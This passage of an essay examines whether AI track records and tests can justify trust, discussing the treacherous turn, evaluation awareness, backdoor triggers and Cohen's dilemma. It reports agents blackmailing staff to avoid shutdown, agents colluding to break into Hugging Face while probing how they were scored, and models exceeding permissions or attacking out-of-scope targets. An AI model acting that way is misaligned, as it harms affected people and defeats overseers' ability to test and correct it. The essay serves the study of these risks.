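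Simplicity gives us a little reason to expect reliability to carry over. Nothing in training would lead a network to learn a rule about midnight on a particular date, so Arvan's example is very improbable. But the simplest rule that fits the training may not be the one the developers wanted. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through levels to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent eventually collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, jumping over gaps and avoiding enemies as skilfully as before.

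"Go right" is arguably a simpler rule than "get the coin", so anyone who trusted simplicity would have picked the wrong hypothesis. The dangerous values of C are therefore more likely to be features that never varied in training than arbitrary dates. Such features include the coin's position, which is harmless, and the presence of a supervisor, whose removal Plaut treats as a critical kind of distribution shift.

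Developers can inspect every number in a network but do not yet understand its mechanism well enough to predict its behavior in general. Engineers can sometimes do much better with simpler devices. A participant in the forum discussion mentions that Intel spent $475 million in 1994 on recalling processors with a faulty division circuit. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, but he says Intel has since avoided another major recall over a design error by using mathematical verification as well as tests. If Arvan's reasoning ruled out every source of confidence, nobody could trust a division circuit. A network is harder to verify because "act as intended" lacks the exact definition that "divide correctly" has, and because the network comes from training, not from people designing it step by step. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) accordingly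 recommends building AI from components with proven properties instead of trying to align an arbitrary finished system.

A severe test is possible if someone has thought of the rival hypothesis and testers can create C without doing harm. Both conditions were easy to meet with the coin, and moving it revealed more about the agent's goal than another million levels with the coin on the right would have. For irrevocable power, people have thought of the rival hypothesis but cannot safely run the test.

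### An AI that founds and runs a company

Developers could avoid much of this difficulty by using AI only for familiar work, but people want a superintelligence largely for work that nobody has done. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes recalls that engineers at his former firm knew exactly what each component had to do. A component might have to output a measurement every so many milliseconds, with noise and drift within set limits, as long as it stayed in a specified environment.

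He contrasts this with an AI that does what Jeff Bezos did, founding and running an innovative company by itself and making $250 billion. This AI might be performing a task that nobody can now imagine, using methods that don't yet exist, to further a plan that nobody has yet conceived. It would judge its success using intuitions from local experience that would take a person years to acquire. Nobody could write down in advance what it should do, and Byrnes thinks this is why such an AI would be so valuable.

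Byrnes thinks that listing what an AI must not do, such as break the law, would not make it reliable, because an AI that followed the letter of the list would find loopholes, however long the list was. For an AI that followed the spirit of the list, "Don't do bad things" would be enough, but nobody knows how to build one that reliably does so. One commenter on his essay observes that much of the safety work on current chatbots does consist of writing ever longer specifications, and another says that today's models seem relatively easy to align that way. This is a fair point about the situations in which people now use these models, but it is weaker evidence about a business of a kind that doesn't exist yet, since the people writing the specification would have to guess what to prohibit.

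A successful company also changes the world around it. If an AI drove its competitors out of business, wrote most of the contracts in an industry and prompted new laws, its record would come from a market that no longer existed. A bridge, by contrast, doesn't change the wind it has to withstand. Byrnes expects the effect to be extreme for advanced AI, with millions of fast systems that keep learning, invent technologies and could restructure society. He doubts that any safe test environment could resemble that.

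More thorough training would reduce the problem but not remove it. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot trained only with an uncluttered surface. If it later finds a vase there, its training is compatible with breaking the vase being bad, neutral or good, and even a cleverer robot could not tell which from that training alone. The developers could add vases to the training, but they cannot add everything, and some future situations will involve things that had not been invented at the time of training. A superintelligence would probably know from reading that people dislike broken vases, but more reading would not settle whether it would act on that knowledge.

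### How far good behaviour has carried over

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. In one, the model imagines it is a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to something potentially lethal and keeping the child safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that good answers to such questions reveal little about agents built on the same model. To be informative, the answers would have to carry over to the model's behaviour inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and that behaviour would have to carry over from one real situation to another.

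Their example shows how much the inputs differ. A questionnaire might state in a few sentences that an AI company will replace the model tomorrow, that the model could secretly copy itself, and that it must decide whether to do so. A real agent in that position would receive office chat about lunch, a fire safety policy and an email about plans for a new model. It would have to work out that the email concerned its own replacement, and nobody would point out that it could copy itself.

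Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite experiments in which good behaviour failed to carry over. Models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training). In another experiment, agents from all the leading providers blackmailed employees to avoid a shutdown, in up to 96% of cases, although the users had asked for nothing harmful. When researchers gave a misaligned model standard training based on human feedback, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary and say that the usual size of the gap between chat and agentic behaviour is unclear. The blackmail figure is a maximum from scenarios designed to provoke trouble, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would do this in an ordinary office, but the result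 does show that models that answer well in conversation can behave very badly elsewhere.

Training a model on one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated tasks. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws without telling them about the flaws. The model then gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the examples were changed so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class, so the code alone did not cause it.

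In a further version of the experiment, the flawed code appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger. This model gave hostile answers almost only when the trigger was present. The researchers had deliberately built a system that acts as intended until circumstance C, and a tester who didn't know the trigger would have given it a nearly perfect record. The experiment shows that a network can easily learn a rule of this form, though it doesn't show that such systems arise by accident.

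Deliberative alignment, in which developers train a model to recall written safety rules and reason about them before it answers, has had encouraging results. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, it makes models more resistant to jailbreaks and requests for harmful content, and substantially reduces covert behaviour. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that it had cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% in evaluations that differed from the training. Some of that improvement may be due to the model recognising the evaluations as tests, but a more than thirtyfold reduction in unfamiliar settings still suggests that good behaviour can generalise. The findings on insecure code also offer some hope, since a network that generalises broadly from bad examples might do the same from good ones.

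These experiments suggest that good behaviour often carries over to new circumstances, but that no one can yet predict when it will. Few people would have guessed that training a model on flawed code could make it hostile, or that stating a good purpose for the code could prevent this.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Millions of users will send a model far more queries than testers can try, and a query that triggers bad behaviour may be very rare. Erik Jones and colleagues published a method in 2025 for estimating this risk from a small sample. For each test query they estimated the probability that the model would respond with some particular undesirable behaviour. This probability can be minute, so testers who only counted bad responses would record zero. They then looked at the highest probabilities in the sample and found that the maximum grew in a regular way as the number of queries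 increased. Roughly,

−ln p_max(n) ≈ A × n^(−b)

where p_max(n) is the highest probability among n queries, and A and b are constants that the researchers fit to the sample.

To take invented figures, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 queries has a one in 100 million chance of triggering the behaviour, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one in a million chance. The power of ten in these odds has fallen by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it falls by a quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 3.4 for a million queries, giving the riskiest query a chance of about one in 2,400. A developer could therefore foresee the behaviour before seeing any bad responses.

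Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts of behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their method extracts more evidence from familiar circumstances than counting failures does, but it assumes that the queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the sample. If users start to ask about something new, or the model gains a new tool, the curve fitted to the test results no longer applies.

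Sampling also catches erratic failures more easily than systematic ones. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic divided the errors of leading reasoning models into bias, which is systematic, and variance, which they call incoherence. As tasks became harder and the models reasoned for longer, incoherence accounted for a growing share of the failures. If that trend continued, accidents would be a larger part of the danger than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Testers would also have a better chance of finding the problem, because an erratic system tends to fail in some of its repeated runs. A system that consistently pursues the wrong goal may pass every run until it meets a situation where that goal and the intended one require different actions, as the CoinRun agent did. But the researchers measured only how the failures divided between the two types, and a small share of systematic failures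 could still cause most of the harm.

### Strange errors

People judge another person's competence by more than their record. A driving examiner who sees a candidate cope with town traffic for forty minutes assumes that the candidate won't mistake a lorry for a cloud on a motorway. The test didn't establish this, but the examiner knows that people who can cope with town traffic can also recognise a lorry on a motorway.

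Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, explain why that assumption is unsafe with machines. They call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if people who knew the right answer would find it radically wrong. In one case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and an image classifier labelled it a gibbon with 99% probability. Researchers have also collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that a standard classifier gets wildly wrong.

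The philosopher Paul Humphreys imagines a man, Roger, who is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube. In one of his rare errors, he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most people would then doubt whether Roger had ever known what a cube was, although his success rate had barely changed. Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that we have to consider what errors are like as well as how often they occur. We can usually judge human experts by the frequency of their errors alone, because we make the same kinds of mistake ourselves.

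They compare a doctor who judges 950 of 1,000 cases correctly with a medical AI that judges 990 correctly. The AI would be the better choice if the two made similar mistakes. It makes a fifth as many, but if its mistakes were on average more than five times as harmful, it would do more harm in total. Someone who knew only the two success rates could not tell which of them does more harm.

One remedy would be to use only systems whose errors never exceed a certain degree of strangeness. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that testers can never be certain a system meets this limit, because they have to infer it from a finite sample, and that the limit would exclude some systems that are more accurate overall. They agree with Buckner that the field lacks a theory of the patterns that cause deep learning systems to make errors. With such a theory, engineers could look for strange errors where they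 are likely to occur.

The image classifiers in these examples are old, and better systems make fewer such mistakes. A superintelligence might make almost none, and some of its strange answers might be correct because it had noticed something that people miss. But it would have learned its abilities very differently from a human, so people could not infer from its excellent work in many fields that it would be sensible in the next one. Current language models are already very capable but have odd weaknesses. Byrnes notes that, despite years of work, nobody has yet made one that users cannot jailbreak.

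### Predicting the result without the moves

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a much shorter argument that people cannot know what a superintelligence will do. If a person could always predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can always predict its decisions. This argument is part of a wider case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he claims that the problem of controlling such a system has no solution, and that people can hope for safer AI but never completely safe AI.

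Yampolskiy's proof about decisions is sound enough if intelligence means the quality of one's decisions. It shows only that no person can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions, so people might still predict most of them. Someone could also predict a decision without matching the system's intelligence by running an identical copy on the same inputs, if they knew those inputs beforehand. Yampolskiy limits the result to specific actions and accepts that statistical predictions may do better than chance.

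A system's results can be predictable even when its actions are not. A club player facing a strong chess engine cannot predict its moves, or she could play as well as it does. She can still predict that she will lose, and she would be right nearly every time. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* bases a research programme on this distinction, aiming to forecast whether a system will succeed or stay safe without forecasting each step. In one example, a model writes a marketing speech. The client may want to be surprised by the speech, and needs to know only that it will follow the outline, persuade the audience and contain nothing offensive.

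However, the chess player's prediction depends on her knowing that programmers built the engine to win, that the rules define winning, and that the engine has beaten many players at the same game. She might be equally confident that a superintelligence would achieve its goal, but that would reassure her only if she knew what the goal was. In CoinRun, an observer could have confidently and correctly predicted that the agent would reach the end of the next level, but would have been wrong to expect it to pick up the coin.

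Results are not always easier to predict than actions. In *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, Spelda and Stritecky show that if people can influence a model only through examples in the prompt, it can be provably impossible even to approximate how many mistakes the model will make when it responds to a restricted request. They see some benefit in this, because attackers would find it just as hard to break the model's alignment predictably. Their result covers one setting, and neither it nor Yampolskiy's argument proves that safety is unpredictable in general. That question remains open, and the answer depends on how much people can learn about a system's goals.

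### How far a claim can reach

By itself, a track record supports a claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the system's failure rate in specified kinds of situations is no higher than some limit. Operators of driverless cars already make limited claims of this sort when they restrict their vehicles to certain streets and weather.

A claim with limits is useful only if somebody notices when the system reaches them. Plaut suggests training agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and then ask for help or do something safe. He and his colleagues tried this in CoinRun with the coin in random places, with moderate success at best. Of the two methods that did best, one asked for help when the agent's probability for its preferred action was low. The other asked at random moments, which worked because an agent stuck at the wrong wall has plenty of time to ask. Several sophisticated detectors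 of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut acknowledges that asking at random moments would be useless if running to the wrong place did immediate harm. And, as with the driverless taxis that call for human help, the arrangement would end if the system's power became irrevocable.

Extending the range by experience alone is slow because it depends on the number of different kinds of circumstance tested, not the number of trials. Suppose a system has behaved well in 20 kinds, with a million trials in each, and the next kind is a random draw from the same source as the first 20. The calculation for failure-free running, with kinds in place of demands, then supports a claim at 95% confidence that the system would behave badly in no more than about 14% of kinds, and the number of trials within each kind does not improve that figure.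 To bring it below 1%, testers would need about 300 kinds. The assumption of a random draw is also optimistic when the next circumstance is irrevocable power, since people would be choosing it because it differs from all the others in the respect that matters.

An explanation can cover circumstances that such a count does not, as it did for the solar probe component that engineers could not test in the sun's corona. According to Byrnes, engineers design each test of such a device to yield many measurements, not just a pass or fail. They compare these measurements with their model's predictions, and a mismatch shows them that they have overlooked something.

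For an AI system, this would mean predicting how it will behave in each new kind of circumstance, and why, before anyone tries it. Researchers could then score these predictions as well as record the system's successes. A run of correct predictions in very different circumstances would be a much better reason to expect reliability in new ones than an equally long run of good behaviour that nobody could explain. It would still matter that the predictions came from an account of the system's motives that also applied when nobody could correct it. Byrnes thinks the field is nowhere near having such an account.

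## When the system can tell that it is being tested

In "On Induction", a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a chicken whose owner feeds it every day of its life and then wrings its neck. By Laplace's rule, a chicken that had been fed 100 days in a row could be 99% sure of its next meal, and its confidence would be highest on the morning of its death.

Russell argued that repetition never makes a conclusion certain. He added that a probability is always relative to some data, and that further data can change it drastically. A man who has seen only white swans may reasonably expect the next one to be white, but less so once he learns that colour varies a lot within many species. The chicken did not know that the farmer fed it because he meant to eat it. A man keeping it as a pet would also have fed it, so the chicken could not have learned the farmer's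 purpose from any number of meals. A long record was even a bad sign, since farmers kill chickens once they are heavy enough.

The farmer ignored what the chicken expected, but a superintelligence might know that people were keeping its record and what they would give it if the record stayed clean. It would then be closer to Wiener's Manichaean devil than to nature, and it could fail the condition of indifference to testing.

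### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher imagines how such a record might arise. Driverless lorries and military drones have accidents, which investigators blame on the software's poor judgement. Smarter versions have fewer accidents, so people conclude, from good data, that smarter AIs are safer. A research group then tests a much more general AI in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage, and it behaves better as it becomes more intelligent. The researchers let it out, and the result is a catastrophe.

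The trend in the story was real. Weak systems do harm mainly through incompetence, which more intelligence fixes. But more intelligence also makes a system better at pursuing whatever goal it has, even one that people would object to. Bostrom calls the moment when this begins to matter the treacherous turn. While the AI is weak, it cooperates, and gets better at it as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough to prevail, it acts on its own values without warning. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes a passage from the same book in which Bostrom explains that the sandbox does not help because friendly and unfriendly AIs both want to get out, and behaving well there is a useful step toward that for either kind.

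He warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept being switched off, and even malfunction in some reassuring way, if it expected the engineers to trust its successor more and to give that successor similar goals. It might also have no plan to deceive anyone. In one of his examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. For years it does this the only way it can, by being helpful and making money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Hidden cameras would not have revealed the problem earlier, because the AI behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching. As with the CoinRun agent that ran to the right, two goals required the same actions until circumstances changed.

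A system can behave differently during a test without being intelligent. Muehlhauser gives the example of digital organisms (small self-copying programs) that evolved to "play dead" while a researcher tested how fast they replicated, and to speed up again afterwards. The organisms did not intend to deceive; presumably those that replicated slowly during the test were the ones that survived it. Training also selects for whatever scores well, so it could in principle have the same effect on an AI model.

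### What a thousand passes are worth

The value of a good record depends on how often a strategic system would fail to notice a test. Let r be the probability that it recognises a test, in which case it behaves well. Let d be the probability that it misbehaves when it does not recognise one. It then passes each test with probability

1 − (1 − r)d

An honest system, which for simplicity always passes, gets through n tests with certainty. If the tests are independent, n passes therefore favour honesty over strategy by a factor of

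1/[1 − (1 − r)d]ⁿ

The table gives this factor for a system that misbehaves half the time when it thinks nobody is testing it (d = 0.5).

| Share of tests the system recognises | After 1,000 passes | After 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 150 to 1 | more than 10²¹ to 1 |
| 99.9% | 1.6 to 1 | 150 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 1.05 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 100% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

An assessor who starts out 90% confident that a system is honest, and who knows that a strategic one would recognise 99.9% of tests, would be about 94% confident after 1,000 passes and 99.9% confident after 10,000. So testing works against a strategic system that occasionally fails to recognise a test. But if the system becomes ten times less likely to miss a test, the testers need ten times as many tests to get the same evidence. If it never misses one, its record gives no evidence that it is honest.

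The independence assumption matters even more here than for ordinary failures. A recognition rate of 99.9% could mean that the system has an independent one in a thousand chance of missing each test. It could also mean that all the tests share a style, which has a one in a thousand chance of deceiving the system. In the second case, a strategic system has at least a 99.9% chance of passing every test, however many there are, and the factor can never exceed about 1.001 to 1. Even if testers invented 20 unrelated styles, each with the same chance of deceiving the system, the factor could not exceed about 1.02 to 1. A million variations on one scenario therefore provide little more evidence than the scenario itself. Testers would do better to look for kinds of test that differ in whatever a system might use to recognise them, although they may not know what that is.

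Assessors would also not know r. If they thought a strategic system was equally likely to recognise 99.9% of tests or all of them, 10,000 passes would favour honesty by just under 2 to 1 instead of 150 to 1. More tests would then hardly help, because a strategic system that had passed so many would almost certainly be one that recognises every test. The assessor who began at 90% could never get above about 95% without some other reason to think that the system is honest or that it can be mistaken about tests.

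John Danaher, a lecturer in law, argues in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015) that Bostrom's idea has more drastic consequences than this. Sceptical theists are religious philosophers who answer the problem of evil by saying that suffering may serve some good that people cannot understand. Danaher thinks Bostrom reasons in the same way when he says that apparently benign behaviour may serve a plan that people cannot detect. If this reasoning is legitimate, no test can count in a system's favour. An AI might also be hiding its abilities by failing hard tests on purpose, as Bostrom suggests. For all anyone knew, Google's driverless car or IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could already be hiding such a plan.

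Danaher sees some merit in two opposite conclusions that could be drawn from this. One is that the idea is absurd, a version of Hume's scepticism applied only to AI, and engineers should carry on with the cautious testing that has served them well. The other is that Bostrom is right, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and stop all AI research.

Hume's doubt applies equally to every record, but the calculation shows that a record is informative when r is low, and r differs from system to system. Watson could not recognize a test, so its designers could take its results at face value. The worry about deception applies to systems that can tell tests from real use and benefit from doing so. Researchers can investigate whether a given system can tell the difference.

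### Dangerous or uninformative

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Russell and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) makes the best-known case that testing fails for the systems that matter most. It concerns long-term planning agents, which are programs designed to prefer whichever plan they expect to best serve a given goal over a long period. One important kind is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that bring it reward. If people can withhold the reward, such an agent has a strong incentive to remove people from the process when it gets the opportunity. Cohen and colleagues argue that long-term planning in general creates similar incentives to deceive people and resist their control.

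To find out whether an agent would escape, testers have to offer it what looks like a chance to do so. A real chance makes the test dangerous, but if the agent realises the chance is fake, it will decline and the test will be uninformative. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Michael Cohen then worked, asks how to test for escape without providing the opportunity. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, warns that testing for existential risks in real environments is itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

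In a third case, the chance is fake but the agent believes it is real. Cohen discussed this case on the podcast of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group. He accepts that the technique would work as long as the agent could be deceived. But researchers might publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that it worked on the most advanced agents of the day, and he thinks it is entirely predictable that none of those results would apply to the first agent able to recognise the test.

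This seems right about the passes, but less clearly right about everything else the researchers would have learned along the way, such as which kinds of training tend to produce agents that try to escape. If a training method had never produced such an agent while agents could still be deceived, that would be some reason to expect the next agent it produced not to try to escape either, but only if the method and the agents stayed similar.

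Cohen also describes a design that would avoid the dilemma by removing the agent's motive to pass a test in order to gain power later. The agent works in episodes inside a sealed room. It cares only about the reward in the current episode, which ends before anyone can carry information out of the room. Cohen thinks people could build such an agent, but he admits that it would be inconvenient for many uses because it could not deal quickly with the outside economy. It would also be a poor candidate for irrevocable power, since running anything important for decades requires caring about what happens after the current episode.

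He considers programs that imitate people much safer than programs that maximise reward. In 2024 he described language models as a mixture of the two and thought their strength came mainly from imitation. Developers have relied more heavily on reinforcement learning since then, so present models are probably closer to the kind he worries about.

### How well current models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by showing models 746 records of conversations and software tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the main purpose was to get something useful or to assess the model. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one sometimes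 worked badly for another.

Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest overall.

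On these figures, today's models recognise far fewer than 99.9% of tests. If a strategic model recognised 90% of them and misbehaved in half of the others, 100 independent passes would favour honesty by about 170 to 1. The score does not translate directly into r, because it is an average over very different tests, and some of the benchmarks that developers use most are among the easiest to recognise. Li and colleagues also had to collect their examples of real use from public sources, which may differ from what a company's customers type.

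Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on how well models notice tests unprompted, since a model that cannot identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has yet found a way to check. A strategic model would have a reason to seem worse at recognising tests than it is.

Some models also mention being tested without being asked about it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Li and colleagues cite, reports that the share of cases in which the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training. During training meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being scored. So developers do not have to teach a model to think about tests, and may find it hard to stop a capable one from doing so. Researchers also changed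 the safety-relevant behaviour of several models by strengthening or suppressing the internal signals associated with this awareness.

Measures of how often a model recognises a test do not always agree. According to *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on a later Anthropic model, that model mentioned being tested more often than its recent predecessors did. A separate automated audit suggested the opposite, but Anthropic believed the audit was wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the company still underestimated the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The critique adds that this makes some of the verdicts too confident but does not show that the model is unsafe.

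In its documentation for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model since September 2026, OpenAI also lists evaluation awareness among the limits on what its alignment tests establish. It found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The second half of Cohen's dilemma, that tests become uninformative, is therefore not yet true of current systems, but it is getting closer to true with each generation.

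### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 bears on the claim that tests are dangerous. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

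In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport blames the testers. He compares the experiment to putting a fleet of experimental driverless cars on a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing for long enough to win a navigation contest. He thinks OpenAI was negligent because it took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and failed to contain it properly. He sees no sign of superintelligence in what happened.

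He is probably right that better isolation would have prevented the attack, but the dilemma is still almost as serious. These agents were far weaker than the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind, and stronger agents need better isolation. If one of the most experienced developers in the world could not contain the agents of 2026, it should have little confidence that it could contain a superintelligence during a test.

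The incident also complicates the other half of the dilemma. The agents tried to find out how they were being scored, so they presumably had some idea that they were being scored, and they misbehaved anyway. Recognising a test leads to good behaviour only if the system thinks the test rewards good behaviour. Li and colleagues also mention that a model may behave badly in an evaluation because it has concluded that its actions there have no real consequences.

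OpenAI then built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, an article by the Italian technology firm noze, Sol did so in 48.2% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra in none. The Michael Dukakis Institute welcomes the result but points out that OpenAI designed, ran and reported the test itself.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a different kind of test, with less comforting results. It put an early version of Astra, with some safeguards off, into a simulated network. The Next Web reported in September that Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an analyst's report, notes that some of this happened even when the instructions made the limits explicit. Astra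 is the more capable model, so part of the increase may come from attacks that Sol would have tried but failed to finish. Even so, nobody would have predicted this result from the first test alone. A score of zero on one test may mean that a model has become better behaved, has learned what this sort of test looks like, or some of each.

Some tests have clearly been informative. OpenAI now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use them, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. In late September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

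Developers can learn from a failed test even when a pass would have taught them little. Suppose an honest system accidentally breaks a rule in one test in 10,000, while a strategic system that recognises nearly every test breaks a rule in five in 10,000. A breach is then five times as likely from the strategic system as from the honest one, so a single breach offsets the evidence from about 4,000 passes. Tests can therefore give developers good reason to hold a system back long after they have stopped giving good reason to trust one. But a developer who has shelved one version will want to release another, and the earlier failure weakens the evidence from any later pass.

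### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that the decisive evidence would come too late whatever the tests were like. The forum post *Do we have a plan for the “first critical try” problem?* picks out two points from his list of reasons to expect disaster. The first is that developers have to get alignment right the first time they operate an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a failure there would kill everyone. The second is that alignment achieved in safe conditions has to carry over to dangerous ones, across a large distribution shift. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the same gap in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as one between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after.

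"First" here means the first time a failure would be final because people could not survive it, though developers may have built and tested thousands of systems by then. The claim is about that system, but all the evidence comes from systems whose failures people can survive. The forum post observes that software hardly ever works on its first test, and asks whether the earlier, safer tries would provide enough data.

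In his essays on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats this as the central difficulty and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". An AI has to reject options for seizing control on inputs that are dangerous to test, but its developers can train and test it only on safe inputs. He adds that this leap from safe to dangerous inputs happens more than once, because later systems and later powers bring new dangerous inputs, each with no second chance.

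Carlsmith does not think the difficulty is hopeless in itself. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him if he could, although Bob has never had the chance. Engineers landed people on the moon on the first attempt. An AI also needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it will actually encounter, not on every one that anyone could imagine. If the first leap succeeds, that is evidence that the general approach works, and people will have a powerful AI to help them prepare for the next leap.

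Both examples depend on knowledge from elsewhere. Carlsmith knows what people like Bob are like, partly because he is a person himself, and the moon was not trying to mislead the engineers. He gives several reasons why AI is harder. People may be unable to judge whether complicated behaviour is good, or to produce good behaviour even when they can recognise it. Testers cannot stage some situations, such as a world in which someone has really cured cancer. The AI may be working against its testers, and its inner workings are opaque. As systems grow more capable, fewer inputs are safe to test, and a highly persuasive superintelligence might be dangerous just to talk to.

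But Carlsmith also thinks people underestimate how much they could learn from behaviour alone. Experiments on people are slow, expensive and subject to ethical limits, whereas researchers can run an AI through an enormous range of safe situations at computer speed. If it resorts to blackmail in one of them, they can vary that situation until they know which details matter. They can repeat this after every change to the training. In time they might develop a science of AI psychology with concepts as useful as "integrity" is for people. Carlsmith expects that AI systems will soon be tested far more than any human in a position of trust, though he adds that trusting an AI as much as a human is not the standard that ultimately matters.

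In his view, much of this depends on the condition of indifference. If people can prevent an AI from faking good behaviour, the remaining leap is a familiar scientific problem. Dangerous inputs might still change the AI's behaviour unexpectedly, but the AI would not be hiding this, and researchers could study similar changes on safe inputs. If people cannot prevent the faking, more tests give a strategic system more practice at passing them.

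People who expect a continuous path, such as Barak, Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that there will be one decisive try, because they expect faults to show up while the stakes are still low. A rough model of the decision to betray shows when this would work. Let P be the system's own estimate of the chance that a betrayal would succeed, G the value it places on success, and B the value it expects from continuing to behave. If a failed betrayal is worth nothing to it, betrayal pays when

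P × G > B

or when P is greater than B/G. Suppose each generation has a slightly better chance of success. If B/G is 0.05, a system will act as soon as P passes 5%. It will then fail about 19 times in 20, if its estimate is accurate, and people will have their warning. If B/G is 0.9, nothing will happen while P rises from 1% to 89%, and then a small further increase will lead to a betrayal that nine times in ten succeeds. So ability can grow smoothly while conduct changes all at once.

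A gradual path therefore protects against systems that are impatient or overestimate themselves. There may well be many of these, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that systems do act badly long before they could get away with it. But a patient system that expects its chances to improve has a reason to wait, because B includes the value of a better opportunity later. Catching the impatient systems would not show that the rest were honest.

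### A thousand simulated years

Developers could put a superintelligence in charge of a simulated world and give it power that nobody there could take back. If it governed well for a thousand simulated years, the strength of that evidence would depend on what the system believed about its situation.

If the system could not tell that the world was simulated, the result would be excellent evidence. The simulation would allow a severe test that nobody can safely run in reality, because developers could undo a transfer of power that would otherwise be irrevocable. By the 3/p calculation, with years in place of demands, a clean thousand-year record would support 95% confidence that the system fails no more than about three times in a thousand years. That limit still allows a 26% chance of at least one failure in a century of real rule. A thousand separate histories of the same length would reduce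 this to about 0.03%, provided they were independent and the simulation was accurate. Developers should also start each history with the transfer of power, because a system that wanted to misuse its freedom might do so early.

It is doubtful that anyone could build such a simulation. Its people, markets and laboratories would have to convince a mind much more capable than its designers. Over a thousand years, a capable ruler would expect scientists to make discoveries, so the designers would have to supply discoveries they had not made themselves. Cohen thinks deceiving a very advanced agent would be hard, and this deception would have to be longer and more detailed than any attempted before.

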